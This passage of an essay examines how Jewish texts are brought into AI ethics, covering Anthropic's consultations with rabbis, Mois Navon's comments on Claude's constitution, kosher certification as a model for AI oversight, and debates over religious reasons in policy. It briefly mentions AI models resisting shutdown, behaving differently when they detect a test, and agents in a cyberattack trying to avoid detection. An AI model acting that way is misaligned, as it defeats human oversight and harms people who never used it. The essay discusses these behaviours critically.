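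It also helps to check what the writer left out. In Ketubot 104a, Rabbi Judah the Prince is dying in pain, and his students' prayers keep him alive. His maidservant throws a jar from the roof, the students briefly stop praying, and he dies. Some supporters of euthanasia cite this story. CCAR concedes that their reading is plausible, but points out that the rabbis who studied the story for about fifteen centuries consistently ruled against euthanasia. A writer may decide that those rabbis were wrong, but presenting the story as "the Jewish view" without mentioning them would mislead readers.

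Under Newman's standard for these arguments, which Washofsky describes as a two-stage test, writers should state the assumption that connects the old text to the new case and then defend it against other readings. The CCAR meets the first part openly in its responsum, where it admits the weaknesses of the woodchopper comparison and develops a separate argument about treatment that no longer heals. Washofsky notes that it then returns to the phrase "salt on the tongue" to describe useless treatment. The phrase is mostly decorative by then, but the CCAR uses it honestly, and it reminds Jewish readers that the problem is old.

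Writers who treat a text as guidance should be willing to follow it when it is inconvenient. Hoze quotes the rule about unanimous convictions as a warning against overconfident algorithms. Taken literally, the rule would require a judge to ignore a high-risk label when all five risk tools agree on it, but to consider the label when only four do. Hoze doesn't recommend this or say what the judge should do instead.

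## Who has brought Jewish sources into AI policy, and who should decide which traditions count?

Anyone can check an essay like Hoze's by looking up its quotations. It is harder to judge what rabbis achieve when they bring Jewish sources to AI companies, because most of those conversations are private.

An early public step came in January 2023, when Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz, a member of the Council of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel, signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics at the Vatican alongside Muslim leaders. The Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life had launched the Call in 2020 as a short list of principles such as transparency, impartiality and privacy, with Microsoft and IBM among the first signatories. Weisz's signature showed that an Orthodox rabbi could endorse these principles, but they are so general that writing them did not require the Talmud.

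### Anthropic's meetings with religious thinkers

Anthropic has asked for more detailed advice. According to The New York Times' *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026), one of its founders began contacting thinkers from different faiths in autumn 2025, and private meetings followed. In an account from AI and Faith, an organisation that advises technology companies, a participant describes two days with fourteen other Christian scholars in Anthropic's San Francisco boardroom at the end of March 2026. Later meetings included Jews, Muslims, Hindus and Sikhs. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that by 19 May the company had talked with people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups.

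According to the New York Times, Anthropic held the talks to learn how it could apply old moral teachings to its models and to raise the possibility that the models are conscious. Many participants had to sign agreements not to reveal unpublished research. Kadous (2026), a Muslim who attended an interfaith meeting that April, writes in *The Coming Flood* that guests could repeat what people said but not who said it, and that he received no fee. Kalman also wrote about an Anthropic gathering, and Berkman Klein Center's *Faith in Anthropic* (2026) quotes his hope that Silicon Valley will stop seeing religious wisdom as "niche and divisive".

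The best-documented Jewish contribution comes from Mois Navon, an Orthodox rabbi in Israel and former computer engineer who helped design the first chip for Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. In the ynet interview *אנשים יוצרים קשר רגשי עם הבינה המלאכותית, אבל ה–AI לא חי* (2026), he describes a two-day meeting of 20 scholars that began on 25 April. Christopher Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, told them that researchers could identify which parts of Claude's network were active in states resembling love, shame or anger, and could turn those states up or down. Navon concluded that his hosts considered Claude conscious. He replied that if they believed Claude was human, they were employing slaves. Navon thinks Claude is a machine that experiences nothing.

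### Navon's 72 comments

Anthropic had also asked Navon for feedback on Claude's constitution. He replied with 72 numbered comments in *Claude's Constitution* (Navon, 2026). Many are edits any careful reader could have suggested. For example, he points out that telling Claude never to deceive users in ways that could cause "real harm" implies that other deception is acceptable.

In some comments, a Jewish source does affect the advice. Anthropic prefers to explain its rules to Claude because it thinks a model that understands the reasons will cope better with new situations. Navon warns that understanding a rule also makes it easier to justify breaking it, and cites Sanhedrin 21b. The Torah forbids a king to take many wives and gives a reason: they may lead his heart astray. Solomon, the wisest of men, wrongly thought he could take many wives without going astray. The rabbis say this is why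 the Torah leaves most of its laws unexplained. In a later comment, Navon says the rule against resisting shutdown should override everything else in the constitution, since a model could persuade itself that humanity needs it to keep running.

Navon also disputes the constitution's claim that a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. He accepts the distinction as a legal one but not as an ethical one. He reads the ban on placing a stumbling block before the blind to mean that Claude shouldn't teach anyone how to commit immoral or illegal acts.

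The page of Talmud that Navon cites, Avodah Zarah 6b, is less strict. It forbids passing a cup of wine to a nazirite, who has vowed not to drink, but only when the two are on opposite sides of a river and the nazirite can't reach the wine himself. That prohibition would not cover a chatbot that repeats what is in every library, because the user could find the information without it. Later authorities often forbid helping a wrongdoer even when he could manage without the help, and Navon follows them. But the river test is useful for a developer because it depends on how much the model's help adds to what the person could already do.

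Navon's longest argument is about consciousness. The constitution leaves open whether Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests count for their own sake. He wants Anthropic to delete every reference to that possibility. If Claude were conscious and could reason as people do, he writes, selling its work around the clock would be slavery, and an apology in the constitution would be no remedy. Anthropic would find that hard to answer, but it doesn't show that Claude isn't conscious. For that Navon relies on a separate belief, which he finds in Jewish thought, that consciousness requires a living body. He calls it "far safer" to treat today's AI as mindless, which is true only if that belief is correct. If it is wrong, Anthropic would be keeping slaves and would no longer be considering that possibility.

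### Did anything change?

Anthropic has described a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation in which the discussion kept returning to mentors, who can act as an outside conscience for someone under pressure. As a result, the company gave Claude a tool it could call mid-task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. With the tool, the company reported, Claude misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests. Anthropic hadn't yet worked out how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from the pause to call it.

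A rabbi could easily find a precedent for the idea in Sotah 36b, where Joseph is about to give in to his master's wife but stops when his father's face appears to him in the window. Finding the story afterwards wouldn't make it the source of the idea, though. Anthropic said in its statement that the talks might inform Claude's constitution, but it didn't announce a change or credit any result to a Jewish text.

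In 2026 representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI met religious leaders in New York for the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable. The Geneva-based Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities organised it, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion*. Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive who helps lead the project, said that regulation can't keep up with AI. She hopes the talks will eventually produce norms that companies will follow. Rabbi Diana Gerson of the New York Board of Rabbis, who took part, said one difficulty is that "religious communities see priorities differently".

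Critics suspect that such meetings are mainly public relations. Brian Boyd, who works with religious groups for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, sees "some aspect of PR" in them but also sincere questioning. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, calls them a distraction at best. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objects that the meetings are premised on companies building these systems, when people should be asking whether they want them at all.

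Some of the Christians who met Anthropic wondered whether the company, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon, was looking for political allies, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Can AI be a 'Child of God'?* Brian Patrick Green, a Catholic ethicist who attended, thought the staff were sincere. In Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, he argues that religious thinkers would quickly spot a pretence. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, replies that it may make more sense to judge executives by their actions and business incentives.

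Véliz has the better approach, since a company can listen sincerely and then ignore what it heard. Green recalls participants asking what they were supposed to do with the information. Navon has published his 72 comments, and Anthropic could publish its answers, saying which comments it accepted and why it rejected the rest. A rabbi who writes a responsum has to explain in roughly the same way why he doesn't follow certain opinions.

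### Kosher supervision as a model for AI

Kalman's suggestion that AI certification could copy kosher supervision depends much less on religion. An atheist could run such a system, because it borrows only how kosher agencies are organised.

A food company that wants a kosher symbol applies to a private agency and pays for its services. The agency checks the ingredients and equipment, signs a contract specifying what the factory may use, and sends inspectors, often unannounced. According to Jewish Action, the Orthodox Union's magazine, the agency briefs its inspector at each new plant on the "critical control points", the stages where something is most likely to go wrong. The inspectors' reports form a record of how different kinds of factories work and fail, although the agency has had trouble making old reports easy to find.

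In *Kosher* (2013), Timothy Lytton, an American law professor, describes widespread fraud in the country's kosher food industry in the early twentieth century, when by one official estimate 40% of the meat sold as kosher in New York City was not kosher. In a passage that The Jewish Press (2013) quotes, he writes that fraud and lax supervision still occur but that the old corruption has gone. By then more than ten thousand American companies were making kosher products, according to Food Safety News' *Kosher Certification* (2013). Over twelve million Americans bought these products because they were kosher, and only 8% of those buyers were religious Jews.

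Lytton gives several reasons for the improvement. A core of committed buyers watches closely and complains. Agencies compete to be trusted, and many of their staff see the work as a religious duty. The agencies also depend on one another. An agency that certifies a cake has to rely on whoever certified the flavouring, so it has a reason to care about that certifier's standards. AI has similar supply chains. Whoever certified a hospital's diagnostic software would have to rely on the certifier of the underlying model, and would lose its own good reputation if that model failed.

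The 8% is also encouraging, because it means about a million careful buyers can keep a system trustworthy for everyone else. But those buyers know what they want. Rabbis argue about details but all agree that pork isn't kosher, whereas no accepted test shows that a powerful AI model is safe. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. A shopper who trusts the wrong label bears the consequences, while a cyberattack by a badly supervised model may harm people who never used it.

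A certifier with few clients would also find it much harder to drop a dishonest one. An agency with 5,000 clients of equal size loses 0.02% of its income if it drops one, while a certifier whose clients were the five leading AI developers would lose 20%. Credit-rating agencies had a similar weakness before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks that created mortgage securities paid for the ratings, a few banks supplied much of the business, and the agencies gave top ratings to securities that later collapsed.

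Israel has put the state in charge of kosher certification through its Chief Rabbinate, but that hasn't solved the problem of who pays the supervisors. The Forward's *Israel To Get Three Star Kosher System* describes a planned reform under which restaurants would pay supervisors through an outside company, because paying them directly could lead to graft. Filber (2024), in *Regulation of the "Kosher" Certification System in Israel*, still found enough faults to propose adding private certifiers under the Rabbinate's oversight.

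American courts have limited the government's power to choose between religious traditions, and a case about kosher food offers a useful model for AI. New York used to define "kosher" by Orthodox rules. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck that law down because the state was taking sides in a religious question. The law that replaced it makes sellers disclose who certified the food and leaves buyers to decide whom they trust. A government could similarly require a chatbot's developer to disclose whose moral principles it used. Disclosure wouldn't work for a model that could help someone make a bioweapon, because it wouldn't enable the victims to protect themselves.

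### Divisions among Jewish thinkers

A company that wants Jewish advice also has to choose whom to ask, and some rabbis want nothing to do with AI. *The Jewish Case Against AI* (Byron, 2026) describes a January 2026 meeting in Lakewood, New Jersey, where leaders of Haredi (strictly Orthodox) communities planned a public fast against AI and discussed keeping it out of schools and homes. They argued that studying Torah requires *ameilut*, or toil, so a person who lets a machine do the interpreting hasn't studied. Other Haredi groups mocked the proposed ban. In May, the head of the Satmar Hasidic dynasty told his followers to avoid phones with preinstalled AI apps, mainly because he feared what they would see.

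Gil Student, an Orthodox rabbi and editor, thinks AI is a tool that Jews should learn to use well. In *The AI Age Is Today's Iron Age*, Student (2026) compares AI to the metalwork of Tubal-cain in Genesis, whom the rabbis blamed for arming murderers, though iron has since been useful for much else. He considers the debate about machine consciousness a distraction from what people intend to do with their new power.

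Others think the nature of AI matters a great deal. J. The Jewish News of Northern California contrasts Mordechai Lightstone, a Chabad rabbi who says that AI will never truly be alive because only human beings have a soul, with the writer Andrés Spokoiny, who asks what difference it makes whether a body is silicon or carbon if it does the same things. Kalman's comparison of AI to humanity's child also leaves room for machines to become persons of some kind. Navon rules this out for anything without a biological body.

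Hollander wants Jewish organisations to campaign for AI safety laws as they have for civil rights. One of his reasons is that 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in a cyberattack on the software company Hugging Face in July 2026 and tried to avoid detection. The incident fits poorly with Student's comparison of AI to iron, since iron can't try to avoid detection. An earlier essay, *Rabbinic Discourse on Artificial Intelligence is Upside-Down (Part 1)*, makes the related complaint that rabbis give most of their attention to the least consequential questions about AI.

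These writers often don't answer one another. Kalman noted in 2024 that Jewish writing about AI is almost as old as AI itself, and named Norman Lamm and the computer scientist Azriel Rosenfeld as pioneers. But he saw little sign that recent authors had read each other's work. An adviser who tells a company what Judaism teaches about AI may therefore be passing on one rabbi's opinion that no other rabbi has tried to refute.

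### Should religious reasons count?

Political philosophers have argued for decades about whether religious reasons belong in lawmaking. John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), held that citizens deciding basic questions of law should rely on reasons that others can accept whatever their religion. Suppose a legislature forbids machines to approve a killing on the sole ground that God made people in his image. Atheists would then have to obey a law based on a belief they reject, whereas they could at least weigh the argument that someone must be answerable for every death. Rawls later accepted that people may bring religious arguments into public debate, provided they offer shared reasons in due course.

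Critics such as the Christian philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff think this is unfair to believers, who have to set aside their deepest reasons while secular citizens may keep theirs. People also disagree about secular ideas such as dignity and autonomy. Religious arguments have helped change bad laws, and the American campaign against slavery relied heavily on them.

Some Jewish writers on AI accept the need for shared reasons. An essay summary in Mosaic's *Artificial intelligence* says that Jews must learn to speak about AI "in a language non-Jews understand", and Navon told ynet that the challenge is to translate Jewish ideas for atheists and people of other faiths. His own comments show that translation can lose part of an argument. He quotes the theologian Eliezer Berkovits, who argued that reason can tell people what is right but can't oblige them to do it, because an obligation has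 to come from someone's will. For readers who prefer to leave God out, Navon offers Thomas Hobbes, who thought agreements were worthless without force to back them. Hobbes's reason works for atheists, but only while someone has the power to enforce the agreement.

A legislature can hear religious arguments and still justify its decision on grounds that everyone can assess. When the American bioethics commission considered cloning, for example, it listened to rabbis and priests, then based its proposed ban on the danger to the fetus.

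Rawls was writing about the state, and an AI company isn't one, but Claude's constitution affects a great many people who never voted on it. In the University of Chicago Law School's *Aziz Huq explores issues of AI alignment*, Huq, a law professor, says that companies borrow words like "constitution" and "oversight" from public life without the mechanisms that make public bodies answer to people. He doesn't accuse them of insincerity. A user who dislikes a model's values can switch to another, but someone whose employer or hospital chose the model usually can't.

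### A rule for choosing among traditions

Anthropic wants Claude to draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints with equal depth, and says its consultations are not about aligning its models with "any one tradition's worldview". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed something similar. Fauria (2026) quotes him in *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* as wanting ChatGPT to reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view.

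Whoever chooses the weights for averaging opinions settles much of the outcome before anyone gives an opinion. Jews are about 0.2% of the world's population, so their opinions would hardly register if every person counted equally. If each of 15 traditions had an equal say instead, the Jewish share would be about 7%. If the Orthodox, Conservative and Reform movements then each had a separate seat, Jews would have three of 17 seats, or about 18%.

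Averaging can also produce nonsense when everyone consulted makes sense. Suppose a company asks Navon and two other advisers about Claude. (Only Navon's answers are real.)

| Adviser | Claude may be conscious | Making a conscious machine work unpaid is slavery | Anthropic may be practising slavery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navon | No | Yes | No |
| Second adviser | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Third adviser | Yes | No | No |
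| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each adviser is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion. A model that followed the majority on every question would give contradictory answers. Its developers would need some basis other than the votes for deciding which answers to give up.

Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, argues that treating religion as a source of principles that a company can extract favours traditions that describe themselves that way and distorts the others. Much of Judaism consists of practices, such as keeping the Sabbath, that can't be reduced to advice for a chatbot. Kadous thought Claude's constitution was already distinctly Western and individualist, with little about community or faith. A document can therefore lean towards one culture even if nobody intended it to.

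Religions have their own rules for dealing with outsiders, but outsiders have no reason to accept them. When Navon asks whose values Claude should have, he begins with the seven laws that the Talmud applies to all humanity. They include bans on idolatry and blasphemy, so a Hindu might not find them universal. Navon calls them only a foundation, and elsewhere recommends building the guidelines on global consensus as far as possible. Relying on consensus would leave Claude without guidance on many of the questions where people most want to know whose values it has.

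Zohar Atkins, a rabbi and philosopher, suggests a way to postpone choosing which traditions count. In Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* (2026), he imagines a "Talmudic AI" that offers users counter-arguments and several points of view instead of telling them they are right. That would suit a person deciding whether to forgive a brother, but a model asked to carry out a cyberattack has to either do it or refuse.

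Su (2026), in *Religion, the constitutional tradition, and AI alignment*, pays more attention to who does the interpreting. She argues that alignment has inherited from Christian theology the problem of how to bind a powerful being so that it reliably does good. Drawing on the historian David Noble and the writer Erik Davis, she adds that movements expecting the end of the world tend to bypass institutions, and that technology culture tends to leave interpretation to a small group of initiates. Anthropic's meetings fit this concern in one respect, because the company chose the guests, kept much of the discussion confidential and alone decides what to do with the advice. That would change if outsiders had a right to see and contest the company's interpretations, but not if the company only added a sixteenth tradition.

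The Catholic Church has dealt with AI companies from a stronger position. On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) of about 40,000 words on AI. In it he rejects the assumption that "technical power automatically confers the right to govern" (quoted in Scientific American). Olah spoke at the presentation. According to Hale's (2026) commentary on a New York Times report, Olah had seen an advance copy and proposed withdrawing because of what it said about machine consciousness, but the pope did not back down. Anyone can read the encyclical and compare it with what Anthropic does.

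No rabbi could publish a Jewish equivalent, and even the Nevins responsum represents the view of one movement's committee. A company that wants Jewish advice would therefore do better to ask several rabbis who disagree and publish their signed opinions with its reasons for following one over another.
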